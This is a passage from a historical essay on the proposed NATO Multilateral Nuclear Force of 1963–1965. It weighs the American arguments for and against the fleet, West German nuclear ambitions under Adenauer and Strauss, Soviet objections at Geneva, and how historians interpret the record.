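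Ball did not want to rule out ending the veto, because he thought ruling it out would help the Gaullists, who wanted Europe to rely less on the United States. Patrick Gordon Walker, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that the Americans would then be raising false hopes. The vagueness let Ball offer the fleet to European federalists as the beginning of a European deterrent and to everyone else as a permanent American safeguard. But the drafters of a treaty would have had to settle the question, unless the allies had agreed to leave it open.

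### What had to be true

The argument depends on West Germany's demand being real and growing. In November 1964, after three days of talks in Bonn and Berlin, Ball told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)* that the German government was still eager and very sensitive to any hint of junior status. Von Hassel told McNamara that his government was afraid of its own people, and that some Germans would push for more if West Germany had no part in a mixed-manned force. He may have been right, but he wanted the fleet, so he had a reason to give this warning whether or not it was true.

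In his memorandum, Ball also listed Strauss and Adenauer among the members of the ruling party who were using French threats to undermine the MLF, and he saw a strong strain of resurgent nationalism behind their campaign. Kennedy had named Strauss as the kind of politician whose pressure the fleet would help a chancellor resist, but eighteen months later Strauss was attacking the fleet. The MLF could still have helped moderates such as Erhard resist that pressure, but it had not won over the people they were trying to contain.

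A share under an American veto also had to satisfy Bonn. If the Germans would not accept, in Kennedy's phrase, a permanently subordinate status, a permanent American veto would presumably have annoyed them sooner or later. Rostow's answer was that they minded being below Britain and France far more than being below the United States. That is plausible, but it depended on Britain joining on the same terms, which Britain was trying to avoid, and on France's force looking less impressive over time.

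Finally, the case for the fleet assumed that nothing cheaper would be enough, and the two presidents were the supporters least committed to that claim. Kennedy had already suggested an executive committee to oversee existing forces. A few weeks later he said that if the MLF did not work out, the United States would have to find another way to reassure West Germany. Gerard Smith, an official who had attended the February meeting, complained in a message held by the National Security Archive that such talk was most counterproductive. Smith had a point about bargaining, since allies were unlikely to pay for a fleet if they expected a free substitute. But Kennedy's remark suggests that he did not think the MLF was the only way to keep West Germany content, whatever he told Macmillan in May.

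Johnson left the matter open too. When Harold Wilson, the new British Prime Minister, visited in December 1964, Johnson said his overwhelming interest was ensuring that West Germany took a full part in some form of multilateral force, according to the paraphrase in the State Department's *Introduction* to its records of the period. He adopted the supporters' aim but did not insist on their fleet. On 17 December, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), he told officials not to press any ally for a binding agreement.

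Merchant had assured Kennedy that the United States would lose nothing by trying, because it could fall back on a looser arrangement of existing forces if the MLF failed. That may have been true in February 1963, but by late 1964 Ball was reporting that the West German government would regard failure, or even a long delay, as a dangerous setback. He also told the British that West German prestige was tied to mixed manning. The Americans had spent almost two years telling Bonn that the fleet was the way to equal standing, so Bonn could now take its cancellation as a refusal of that standing.

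## The case against: the share would not satisfy Bonn, and it would look like proliferation

Bundy heard Merchant and Rostow make the case for the fleet in February 1963. By his own account, he more than once let its supporters persuade him when he might well have been more sceptical. By June he wanted Kennedy to stop pressing the allies to accept it, because he doubted that they would value a share in weapons they could not fire. Other critics feared that the West Germans would treat a share as a first step to a bomb of their own. The Soviet government objected that any share in nuclear weapons was already proliferation.

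### Paying for missiles that only Washington could release

West Germany already depended on an American president to fire American missiles in its defence, and paying 40 per cent of the fleet's cost would not have changed that. The share was therefore likely to reassure West Germans only if they didn't realise how little difference it made. Washington could hardly hide this from West German politicians, because American diplomats had to reassure Moscow by explaining that the allies would be able to prevent a launch but not order one.

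The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, made a similar point in March 1964. It reported that some American supporters hinted at giving the allies "the illusion of nuclear participation" while Washington kept actual control. The more realistic supporters, it thought, saw that Europeans would want something more concrete before they took on a larger share of the bill. (The newspaper also believed that the fleet would consist of submarines, so its writer had not followed the details closely.)

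Bundy had put his own doubts in writing on 15 June 1963, shortly before Kennedy left for Bonn, Rome and London. He began the *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* by conceding almost all of the supporters' case.

He asked the president to assume that Macmillan agreed to join, that the Italians followed in August or September at the earliest, that a drafting group finished within the year, and that in 1964 the Senate accepted both a treaty and a change to the atomic energy law. He argued that even then the United States should not want the result.

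Bundy's reasons came largely from his survey of allied opinion. In Britain almost nobody of political standing favoured the fleet, and the few who did were being loyal to Washington, so British voters would see joining as subservience. In Italy the issue would divide people, and the fleet's backers mostly wanted to follow the American lead and keep up with the Germans. Greece and Turkey approved on the clear assumption that the United States would pay their bills. In West Germany, the ally that supporters most wanted to satisfy, he found no strong wish for the fleet. The most common reason Germans gave for approving it was that they had to keep the Americans happy.

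Eighteen days earlier, Kennedy had described the Germans as far more impatient in his letter to Macmillan. Bundy's memorandum is probably the better guide to German enthusiasm, since he was not trying to recruit an ally. But he was arguing for a change of course, which gave him a reason to understate German support, and he cited no polls and named no German sources.

Bundy found real enthusiasm for the fleet only among committed European federalists such as Monnet, who wanted a clear American offer to give up the veto early if a genuinely European force became practicable. He favoured making the offer but called it "a debating trick, for the present", presumably because no European government existed that could take over the decision to fire. The fleet's keenest supporters therefore wanted it for a feature it would not have for years, if ever.

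Bundy also noticed that support came from foreign ministries and very seldom from the treasuries and defence ministries that would have to pay for the force. Kennedy would have to use political capital to change the law so that he could arm allies who were themselves divided, and he could not claim a military need because his officials had said too often that there was none.

Even so, Bundy did not want to drop the plan abruptly, because he thought that would be wrong on the merits and would damage American prestige. He still believed that the force could work, and that the United States would have been in worse trouble if it had proposed nothing after Nassau, because de Gaulle would then have faced no competing proposal. He advised Kennedy to remove the deadline and widen the talks to include consultation, control of weapons, other weapons systems and the coordination of existing forces.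 He wanted Kennedy to settle this with Adenauer in person, since nobody else would object much if Bonn agreed.

French critics objected to shared control itself, not only to the American veto. The reasoning behind a national force is that an adversary will believe a nuclear threat only from a government whose own country is at stake. A committee of governments, most of them not yet under attack, would be even less believable than an American president. Bundy warned that many in France besides de Gaulle held this view, and that many saw a force subject to American consent as an attack on their own force. Still, General Beaufre, a French strategist, told a meeting recorded in the Institute for Strategic Studies' *European Study Commission* that France could not conceive of its defence outside the alliance. But the argument for a national force applies equally to West Germany, and French leaders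 did not want a German bomb.

### A first step towards ending the veto

Von Hassel had warned that Germans would push for more if they were left out of the fleet, but critics could reply that he would do the same once West Germany had joined. The Harvard Crimson reported that he had talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto as soon as the fleet was a military reality. It concluded that 40 per cent of the costs was "not too high a price" for a chance of some nuclear independence.

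The British Labour Party had similar worries. At the Institute for Strategic Studies' meeting in November 1963, one member reported that Labour disliked the MLF and cared more about how to put existing nuclear forces under multilateral arrangements. Labour won office in October 1964. Alberque (2017) writes in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* that the new government was uneasy partly because of the prospect of West German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. In response, it proposed the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), which would have combined existing national forces with a smaller mixed-manned part. This would have narrowed the gap between Britain and West Germany mainly through British concessions.

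Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, gave the fullest version of the argument on 2 July 1964. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1964), he quoted Strauss, who in 1961 had called possession of nuclear weapons a symbol of sovereignty. He also quoted Jäger, a spokesman for the Bundestag's military committee, who had described the MLF as a temporary solution and said that a lasting partnership required an end to nuclear monopolies. Zorin predicted that West Germany would get the limits on its share removed one by one, as it had done with most of the 1954 limits on its conventional weapons.

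Zorin was hostile and quoted selectively, and his precedent is weaker than it looks because the procedure for lifting the 1954 limits did not cover atomic weapons. American statements gave him stronger evidence that the veto was temporary. Johnson had said in November 1963 that an evolution towards European control was "in no way excluded" as Europe united, and Rusk had said in April 1964 that "much could flow" from the first step.

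He also worried about training, pointing out that one of the two West German lieutenants on the trial ship *Biddle* would work in the engine room and the other with the missile crew. The ship's missiles were not nuclear, so these men would not have learned much about a bomb. On the planned fleet, West German sailors would have learned to maintain and prepare Polaris missiles. That knowledge would have helped a government that already had warheads, but it would not have taught anyone how to make them.

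Sir Paul Mason, the British delegate, answered Zorin by citing West German assurances. Erhard had said that May that his country had renounced making atomic, biological and chemical weapons and sought "no national control over nuclear weapons". Von Hassel had said a year earlier that West Germany was not going back on its renunciation or trying to obtain the weapons by other means. These assurances do not contradict von Hassel's hope of ending the veto, because a force under European control would not have been a national one. But they do not show what a later defence minister would have wanted once German crews were at sea and the American veto was gone.

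### Whether a placebo could whet the appetite

It is hard to see how a share could be both worthless to Bonn and a proliferation risk. If West Germany could do nothing with the fleet, joining it would not seem to bring a German bomb any closer.

Both objections can be right if the share would not have let West Germany fire missiles on its own but would have helped it in other ways. West German sailors would have gained experience, the Bundestag would have got used to voting money for nuclear forces, and Bonn would have had a seat from which to ask for better terms. It would also have had more reason to ask if its expensive share did not give it what it wanted.

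But Bundy's evidence fits badly with this. If West Germans were joining mainly to please the Americans, they had little desire for nuclear weapons that the fleet could strengthen. They would have paid their 40 per cent with some resentment and perhaps asked for less. Critics could use Bundy's evidence to call the fleet a waste of money or von Hassel's to call it a risk, but the two gave conflicting accounts of what West Germans wanted. Supporters gave a third account, in which the Germans wanted equality with Britain and would stop asking once they had it.

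American arms-control officials thought that how long the MLF satisfied West Germany would also depend on whether other countries decided to build nuclear weapons. In August 1964 William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent Rusk the State Department's *Draft Position Paper* on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It named India, Israel, Japan and Sweden as countries that could decide to build a bomb. If one of them did, the paper warned, Bonn would probably come to feel that it had accepted second-class status by limiting itself to the MLF, even though the force's supporters had promised it first-class citizenship.

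### The Soviet objection in Geneva

The Soviet government and the United States both said they wanted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they defined the spread differently. Under the American draft attached to Foster's paper, nuclear powers would promise not to transfer weapons, directly or through an alliance, "into the national control of individual states". That wording would have allowed a jointly controlled fleet. Zorin wanted a treaty that closed every route to the weapons, including shared ownership or control through an alliance.

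Zorin devoted much of his July speech to the American delegates' metaphor that West Germany would have its finger on the safety catch and not on the trigger. He asked whether anyone could believe that practical people in Bonn would "pay milliards of dollars for a fiction". He reversed the placebo argument, concluding that the share must be real because Bonn was willing to pay for it. He added that if the Americans thought the fleet would stop West Germany from building a bomb, they must expect it to quench Bonn's "nuclear thirst" about as well as a bomb would. This does not follow if Bonn mainly wanted standing, because it could then accept a substitute that gave it less power than a bomb but enough standing.

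Zorin's legal argument, that joint ownership was a form of ownership, was stronger. The State Department had told Congress in May 1964 that the fleet might require a change in the law against transferring nuclear weapons, and Zorin asked why that would be necessary if the United States kept full control. Merchant's team had wanted to change the custody law. The Americans would still have had a veto, but Zorin was right that the allies would have gained some legal hold on the weapons.

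Manfred Lachs, the Polish delegate, raised the concern that joint disposal could turn into joint control, then joint possession and then joint ownership, with almost invisible boundaries between them.

Mason replied that if the Soviet government feared the fleet, it should sign a treaty quickly, because NATO would then have to design its arrangements to comply. A treaty would have protected the Soviet Union only if it prohibited the fleet. Under the American wording, signing would have meant accepting that a mixed-manned force was not proliferation.

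Soviet leaders had reasons to exaggerate, since the MLF was dividing NATO and helped them portray West Germany as a threat. In private they had been more flexible. Alberque recounts that Khrushchev told the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in October 1963 that he would not oppose NATO's sharing arrangements if a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted a treaty that explicitly banned multilateral forces. The East Germans asked Moscow to at least keep opposing the MLF in public, for propaganda. Weeks later, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Kennedy and Rusk that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty if they dropped the fleet.

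Soviet fear of West Germany nevertheless seems to have been real. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, did not object to the existing arrangements for American warheads in Europe, but he expected West Germany to get the fleet's unanimity rule replaced by majority voting, which would end the American veto. According to a record held by the National Security Archive, Rusk told Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, that Dobrynin insisted his government objected only to the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk added that he would think the same if he were Russian and did not know what the real arrangements would be. He hoped the Soviets would come to see the fleet as more secure than the existing bilateral arrangements, under which American warheads sat on allied bases.

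### How far the fleet stood in the way of a treaty

Foster's paper reported that the Soviets had cited the MLF as the only obstacle to an agreement. For more than a year, American negotiators had tried to use this as leverage, telling the Soviets that unless they accepted the American wording, the fleet would come into being with no treaty to limit it. But signing would look like approving the fleet, and the Soviets were unlikely to do that while they had any hope that the allies would never build it. The paper conceded that the American approach might have stalled the treaty until the allies settled the MLF's future.

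Foster's agency proposed a separate American letter rather than giving up the fleet. The letter, which the Soviets would not have to endorse, would promise that the European clause would never increase the number of independent authorities able to use nuclear weapons. A united Europe could then inherit the British or French force but could not become an additional nuclear power. Ball preferred to leave the allies uncertain about the veto, but the agency argued against this because Congress was almost certain to insist on limits anyway.

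The agency also hoped that the fleet's non-nuclear members would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons of their own, but the idea met resistance. Rusk and Cyrus Vance, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, worried about demanding a pledge that other countries did not have to make, according to the State Department's *Summary of Actions* from June 1964. The Italians were reluctant. The West German government would not extend its 1954 promise beyond its Western European treaty partners, and especially not to the Soviet Union, unless it got something in return. Bonn may only have wanted to keep a bargaining chip, but its refusal made the Soviet case easier to believe.

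After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, Johnson asked an outside panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, to study how to stop other countries from following. Its chairman was Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. The panel reported in January 1965 that work on a nonproliferation treaty should not wait for a decision on an Atlantic force. It thought the two aims might not seriously conflict until the future of the MLF or the ANF was clear, and that if they did, the government should carefully review which mattered more. In the meantime, it wanted Washington to assure the Soviets that the force could never fire without American consent and that its members could change the voting rules only unanimously. The unanimity rule directly addressed Dobrynin's fear, since it would let the United States block any move to majority voting.

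The committee could not agree on whether West Germany needed a shared fleet. Several members thought that something like the MLF or the ANF might be essential to stop it from eventually acquiring its own weapons. Others thought that a larger part in consultation and planning would be enough, and that Washington could tell the Germans that American troops would leave if West Germany acquired its own bomb. A third group wanted to emphasise German reunification, which they thought incompatible with a German bomb. All wanted the government to keep looking urgently for alternatives.

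Johnson did not publish the report. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Bundy told him that Rusk had "real doubts" about its recommendations and advised him to reserve his position. Senator Robert Kennedy, the late president's brother, first publicly raised the idea of changing the fleet to get a treaty in June 1965. In the White House's *Senator Robert Kennedy's Statement on Nuclear Proliferation* (1965), an aide compared his speech with the Gilpatric report and with recent memoranda by Rusk and the arms-control agency, and found that only the speech suggested modifying the MLF to meet Soviet objections.

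According to a record at the National Security Archive, the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, complained to Rusk in July that the speech and an article by Foster appeared to put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of other aims, including the MLF. American officials had spent two years telling Moscow that the fleet and a treaty were compatible, and Bonn now worried that Washington would choose the treaty.

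## How much did West Germany want its own weapon?

Merchant spent the spring of 1963 trying to interest allied governments in the fleet, and he asked the State Department's intelligence bureau whether those governments minded having no share in nuclear weapons. Thomas Hughes, who ran the bureau, sent the answer to Rusk on 5 June as Research Memorandum REU-44, *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries* (Hughes 1963). He reported that Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Greece were relatively satisfied with the existing arrangements, and that only West Germany had become "restive". His staff could find no Turkish statement either way.

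The survey covered only those six countries. Hughes left out France, which was determined to have its own weapons; Norway and Denmark, which did not want a share in anyone's nuclear weapons; and three small members of the alliance.

One of the six governments was dissatisfied, which was awkward for Merchant. Belgium and the Netherlands were willing to consider a shared force, but largely because they thought other allies wanted one or because they hoped it would prevent a German bomb. Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, told Ball on 28 May that he was convinced the Germans would get nuclear weapons if they had no part in the MLF. He thought they would need two or three years with French help and many years without it.

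Hughes used only leaders' statements, public and private. He did not look at budgets, laboratories or opinion polls, and he warned that even the statements were hard to interpret. A government that asked for a share in control might only want a voice in strategy and see no other way to get one, while a government that asked for a share in ownership might want control. He added that positions that had seemed clear tended to change when an actual case tested them.

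### What German leaders told the Americans

Hughes found no consistent German position. Politicians in Bonn denied wanting to change anything, then called for some multilateral control, then hinted at eventual nuclear "parity" with Britain and France. He could not always tell whether parity meant the Germans acquiring weapons or the British and French giving theirs up.

In public, the West German government denied wanting its own bomb. Strauss, as defence minister, told Newsweek in February 1961 that it absolutely did not want nuclear weapons of its own. He wanted German forces to have missiles and aircraft that could carry them, and was satisfied with American custody of the warheads. Adenauer went a little further that November. The New York Times reported him as saying that NATO should be able to order the use of atomic weapons without the American president's prior authorisation, in case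 nobody could reach him in time.

The private remarks are more revealing, but they reached Washington by less reliable routes. Hughes took the most interesting one from an unevaluated intelligence report. In June 1962 an American source asked Strauss whether pressure for a German deterrent would become overwhelming if France completed its force and Britain kept its own. Strauss said there would certainly be some pressure, but that it would become overwhelming only if the United States seemed to be disengaging from Europe, and he saw no sign of that. He wanted a NATO or European nuclear force because he thought the existing imbalance was unsound.

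Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, talked to Adenauer in Bonn in January 1963, after the Nassau conference, and reported the conversation to the Americans. By Stikker's account, Adenauer pointed out that Germany supplied most of NATO's troops and said that nobody could ask them to bleed to death if Germany had no voice in the decision on atomic weapons. Adenauer also said he could not be sure that the Americans would keep their promise to make the weapons available.

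In April 1963, according to Hughes, Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder reportedly told Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that without the MLF the Germans would ultimately seek nuclear status equal to that of Britain and France. Schröder preferred the fleet, mainly for political and psychological reasons.

Strauss and Schröder had thus given the Americans different warnings. If Strauss was right, American troops in Germany mattered more than the fleet, and dropping the fleet would be dangerous only if Germans took it as a sign that the Americans were leaving. Schröder's warning implied that a refusal would eventually be enough to start a German programme, even if the troops stayed. Kennedy made much the same forecast in a letter to Macmillan a few weeks after Schröder's conversation.

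Strauss's answer seems the more credible of the two, if the report is accurate. He wanted a European force and could have argued for it by making a German bomb sound much closer, but he played the danger down. Schröder was asking in the same conversation for a solution to the control problem that would not make Europeans feel inferior, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad.

Two statements from May 1963 show how much German officials disagreed about the American veto. Heinrich Krone, a minister close to Adenauer, told Kennedy that the United States held 97 per cent of the alliance's power and must therefore have the ultimate responsibility. He said Adenauer agreed. Von Hassel, who hoped to end the veto once the fleet existed, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine that France would never join a force that one state could block. None of the German leaders whom Hughes quoted asked for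 warheads under German control.

### A say over other people's weapons

Bonn had a practical reason to want a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Lutsch's *The Persistent Legacy* (2015) describes its aim as co-determination, meaning some part in deciding what would happen to the country in an emergency. West German forces were getting aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, but their government had neither the right nor the means to stop them from delivering those warheads if SACEUR ordered it. Bonn got no assurance on this until 1968, when Johnson promised not to order German forces to carry out a selective nuclear strike if the chancellor objected.

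West Germany was also the likely battlefield. NATO's plans in the mid-1950s put the main defence at the Rhine. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, West German generals argued that only access to nuclear weapons could offset the Soviet advantage in numbers and spare the country intolerable losses. Access could mean American warheads on German missiles, and Adenauer in principle preferred to rely on the American arsenal.

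Adenauer feared both that the Americans would use their nuclear weapons and that they would not. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, which draws on unpublished records of his conversations, recount that Dulles told him in February 1959 that the United States was ready to risk nuclear war over Berlin. Adenauer insisted that the Western powers must not use nuclear weapons under any circumstances to reopen the roads to the city. In 1962 he told another American official that nothing would happen if the Soviets knew they would face a full counterstrike in every case.

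A German bomb might have helped with his second fear, by adding a threat that did not depend on an American president. It would not have helped with the first, because Bonn still could not have stopped an American bomb from falling on German soil. For that it needed a veto, or at least a say in the decision. The wish for a voice and the wish for a bomb were therefore separate, and a government could have one without the other.

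Schrafstetter's *The Long Shadow of the Past* adds a motive besides equality with Britain and France. Bonn thought the mere possibility of a West German weapon would give it leverage in negotiations with Moscow over reunification. It would have that leverage as long as the Soviets could not rule the weapon out, and would lose it by renouncing the option without getting anything in return.

### The talks with France and Italy

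In the late 1950s West German leaders went beyond talking about a nuclear option. In the autumn of 1956 Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, proposed that France and West Germany cooperate on armaments, possibly including nuclear ones. The two countries signed an agreement in January 1957 on research into "new weapons". Geppert and Löttel note that it mainly concerned delivery systems, though these might have carried nuclear warheads. Italy joined in November 1957, and the three governments kept the arrangement secret.

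Strauss was the driving force on the German side. In his memoirs, published some thirty years later, he recalled Adenauer telling him to go ahead, but adding that if there was trouble, Adenauer knew nothing about it. He also recalled his French counterpart, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, telling him that the 1954 pledge left the Germans free to make the weapons abroad with French help. Geppert and Löttel are cautious about trusting Strauss on this, though the pledge did not rule out production abroad.

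De Gaulle abruptly ended the project after returning to power in 1958, and nobody can know whether it would have produced a weapon. The project does show that Adenauer would consider a share in nuclear production abroad as long as another government took the initiative and he could deny involvement. He was less willing to act alone, and Geppert and Löttel have found no sign that his government tried to continue the work by itself. He may have wanted only a European project, or he may have thought a German one was impossible.

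Rusk later suspected that France and West Germany had revived the idea in their 1963 treaty. His department's intelligence analysts found no evidence of a secret joint programme, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. The French denied that Germans were involved in Pierrelatte, their uranium enrichment plant, and the Germans said they had no intention of helping with French weapons. These denials prove little, but the analysts' finding carries more weight because their own secretary of state suspected otherwise.

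### What Adenauer said behind closed doors

The best evidence that West Germany seriously wanted its own weapon comes from Adenauer's statements to his cabinet, where he was not trying to impress allies. In July 1956 reports appeared that the United States planned to cut 800,000 troops, many of them overseas, and rely more on nuclear weapons. Adenauer told his ministers that if the West was going to rearm in this way, they should interpret the 1954 pledge under *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, the legal doctrine that a treaty may stop being binding when circumstances change fundamentally. In October he said that West Germany should use Euratom to gain the ability to make its own nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. The following February he said that West Germany could revoke its renunciation at any time.

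He may have gone further and said that the government should demand the production of nuclear weapons in West Germany. The remark appears in an excerpt from the cabinet minutes of 19 December 1956, copied in the defence ministry. On 18 January 1957 the chancellor's office asked everyone who had received the minutes to replace that page, and the official version does not contain the remark.

Adenauer wrote in his memoirs that Dulles had endorsed his reading of the pledge at the London conference in 1954, declaring loudly enough for the whole room to hear that it held only as long as circumstances stayed the same. The American conference record does not mention this. One of Adenauer's aides could not remember it, and another confirmed only the gist. Geppert and Löttel also point out that Adenauer did not bring Dulles into the story until after Dulles died in 1959. They think Adenauer probably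 embellished it, though Dulles may have said something vaguer in private.

He told the story to de Gaulle and to the American ambassador in the summer of 1960, and to his own Defence Council, a cabinet committee, in October 1961. In July 1963 he told it to an American journalist and asked him to keep it to himself.

Yet Adenauer did not press for a German weapon when he had the chance. De Gaulle told him in July 1960 that he did not believe Germany could do without atomic weapons forever if other powers kept theirs, but Adenauer did not take up the hint. In January 1963, a month after the Nassau agreement, he told de Gaulle that Germany wanted no atomic bombs unless world events forced it to.

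Strauss was more direct in the Defence Council in December 1961. He said it would be logical for Germany to follow the same course as Britain and France, but that this was impossible and the solution was a NATO nuclear force. This is strong evidence for the supporters of the MLF, because Strauss was telling colleagues, not Americans, that he would accept a shared force in place of the national one he wanted.

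### Atlanticists and Gaullists

By 1963 the governing Christian Democrats were dividing over how far to rely on Washington. The Atlanticists, including Erhard, Schröder and von Hassel, put the American alliance first and wanted the fleet. The Gaullists, who came to include Adenauer and Strauss, suspected Washington of making deals with Moscow at Germany's expense and wanted closer ties with France.

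The August 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests made the split public. Schröder welcomed it, Adenauer strongly opposed it, and Strauss compared it to the Munich agreement of 1938. Schrafstetter gives three reasons for the anger in Bonn: the Americans had not consulted their ally enough, the treaty confirmed the 1954 renunciation, and East Germany could sign it too, which looked like recognition of a second German state. A politician could therefore oppose the treaty on these grounds without wanting West Germany to test nuclear weapons.

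The labels did not match fixed views about nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Strauss had rejected de Gaulle's idea of Europe as a "third force" between the superpowers because he thought it would encourage neutralists in Germany. But by late 1964, in Ball's view, Strauss and Adenauer were both using French threats against the fleet.

Neither camp publicly campaigned for a purely German bomb. The Gaullists' alternative to the MLF was a European deterrent. It would have had to start from French weapons, and de Gaulle had already ended one joint project. Adenauer preferred depending on the United States to relying on France alone. He told the French foreign minister in December 1959 that the European countries did not have the money to balance Soviet nuclear forces by themselves.

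The opposition was more cautious. Fritz Erler, the Social Democrats' defence expert, told General Norstad in 1960 that the allies should agree on general rules for using nuclear weapons and leave the decision to the American president. Thousands of Germans protested in 1958 against equipping their army to carry American warheads, although the movement soon faded. A chancellor who announced a national nuclear weapons programme would probably have faced much larger protests.

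### The historians' dispute

Historians disagree about this record. According to Geppert and Löttel, most think Adenauer reluctantly accepted the 1954 renunciation as a condition of joining the West. Others think his central aim, which he carefully hid, was to make West Germany a sovereign nuclear power. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) is the best-known book on that side, and Matthias Küntzel's *Bonn und die Bombe* (1992) takes the same side. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, likewise writes of West Germany's "pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969" and thinks American threats of abandonment helped end it.

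Geppert and Löttel doubt the assumption, shared by both groups of historians, that Adenauer wanted a bomb in principle and only circumstances stopped him. They argue that he deeply distrusted his own countrymen, whom he considered unstable and easily led, and so had a reason not to want them to have nuclear weapons. They admit that they cannot prove that this distrust affected his view of the bomb. The link is plausible, but he also feared that West Germany would become a third-rank power without such weapons.

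Lutsch treats West Germany's desire for co-determination as central. Lahti's *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2009) finds that West Germany kept the option of producing weapons but had no feasible way to do so alone, because other powers were very likely to react strongly. She praises Trachtenberg's book but thinks he overstates the importance of Germany's nuclear status.

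Bollfrass reports in *Strategic Gossip* that political scientists who classify countries by whether they pursued nuclear weapons disagree about West Germany. He and Darren Lim think some of them have exaggerated its ambitions by reporting only the evidence that confirms a narrow indicator, treating projects with allies as signs of independent ambition, and combining plausible intentions from the 1950s with a nuclear industry that West Germany acquired a decade later. Bollfrass adds that much of the relevant German documentation is available, as Jonas Schneider's archival study shows.

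The second and third of these criticisms apply to the strongest evidence. The 1957–58 talks were a project with allies, and Adenauer made his boldest cabinet remarks in 1956 and 1957, when the country had little nuclear industry to make a weapon. Even so, he told his ministers that the country should be able to make nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. He was at least considering making them, so "a wish for status" is too mild a description.

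Part of Trachtenberg's argument would hold even if he were wrong about Adenauer. Bollfrass credits him with showing how Soviet concern about a nuclear-armed Germany fuelled hostility in the early Cold War. Soviet leaders could have feared a German bomb even if no one in Bonn had decided to build one.

### A plan, a hedge or a threat

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "ambition" for three kinds of behaviour. A government has a plan if it has decided to build a weapon and begun to prepare. It is hedging if it keeps the legal and technical option open without deciding. It is making a bargaining threat if it encourages others to believe it might build a weapon, in order to get something else. The same sentence from a minister can fit any of these, so Hughes's method could not distinguish between them.

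If West Germany had planned to build its own bomb, historians would expect to find a feasibility study with costs and dates, an order to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium outside international inspection, and some discussion of who would protect the country before its weapons were ready. Geppert and Löttel searched the newly opened Defence Council minutes and Adenauer's unpublished papers and found no detailed thinking on feasibility, timing or protection, and no concrete step to reverse the 1954 renunciation.

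The replaced page of December 1956 is a reason for some caution, because it shows that officials were willing to alter the minutes. A whole programme would have been harder to hide, since it would also have left budgets, contracts and staff. The British government investigated in 1969, after senior French officials warned that West Germany was secretly working towards a national force. According to Bollfrass, months of analysis led to a draft technical report that found no evidence of a military nuclear programme and judged that one would be technically difficult even if Bonn wanted it. This finding does not settle what Strauss hoped for in 1957, but it is strong evidence against a plan that lasted through the 1960s.

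The evidence that West Germany wanted to keep the option of its own weapon is much better. Adenauer repeatedly told his ministers that the pledge was revocable, and in June 1962 he told journalists that he opposed an American proposal to bar non-nuclear states from ever getting nuclear weapons. The clearest proof would be an instruction to German negotiators to protect a legal exemption, without an order to prepare to use it.

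If German leaders were using the bomb as a bargaining threat, they would have told foreigners one thing and each other another, or set out in an internal paper what to demand in return for giving up the option. Some of what they said abroad does look like a bargaining threat. Strauss warned that discrimination could one day produce "a new kind of Führer" who would promise Germans nuclear weapons and get them. The British ambassador in Bonn reported that German leaders feared a demagogue of this kind. Schrafstetter points out that the Germans themselves had supplied this argument, which some officials in Washington then accepted. The warning was convenient because the speaker could predict a German bomb without saying that he wanted one.

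Adenauer's remarks about the revocable pledge are harder to explain as pure bluff, because he made them at home first. He was probably hedging and then found the hedge useful in negotiations. If so, the fleet would not necessarily have persuaded him to give up the hedge. In July 1963 he told the American journalist that West Germany had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons, since the American arsenal or the multilateral force seemed likely to work when needed. He then told the story about Dulles. He was prepared to accept a share in the force while keeping a way out of the pledge.

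Kennedy had told Macmillan that restraint might become impossible once Adenauer retired. Geppert and Löttel conclude that Adenauer was the last chancellor to be so ambivalent, and that acceptance of a non-nuclear Germany began to take hold under Erhard.

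## Why the fleet was never built, 1963–1965

Erhard, who became West German chancellor in October 1963, supported the fleet and was still asking for a share in nuclear weapons in December 1965. West Germany, the ally Washington most wanted to satisfy, therefore never rejected the offer. But Johnson had stopped pressing for the fleet in December 1964, and no European government had taken over persuading the others.

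### Merchant's mission and Kennedy's second thoughts

The allies showed more interest than Merchant had expected when he left for Europe in February 1963. According to Time, the West German, Italian and Belgian governments were "frankly interested", although some allied politicians said the cost would keep them from strengthening their conventional forces, which Washington also wanted. The Dutch prime minister, Jan de Quay, told Stikker that he would gladly support a NATO nuclear force, even if it isolated France. In March his ministers broadly agreed that some form of nuclear sharing was inevitable and that France would not resist much, according to cabinet papers published by the Wilson Center.

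Washington's enthusiasm faded first. A month after Merchant got his German promise, Time reported a rumour at NATO headquarters that the Americans had suddenly lost interest in the fleet. Firmer evidence dates from mid-June, when Bundy advised Kennedy to drop the deadline. Bundy later told Johnson that Kennedy had reacted "very strongly and affirmatively". Bundy did not know Kennedy's exact reasoning, but thought that in the second half of 1963 the president mainly felt that the fleet was not worth having if he could get it only by intense American pressure.

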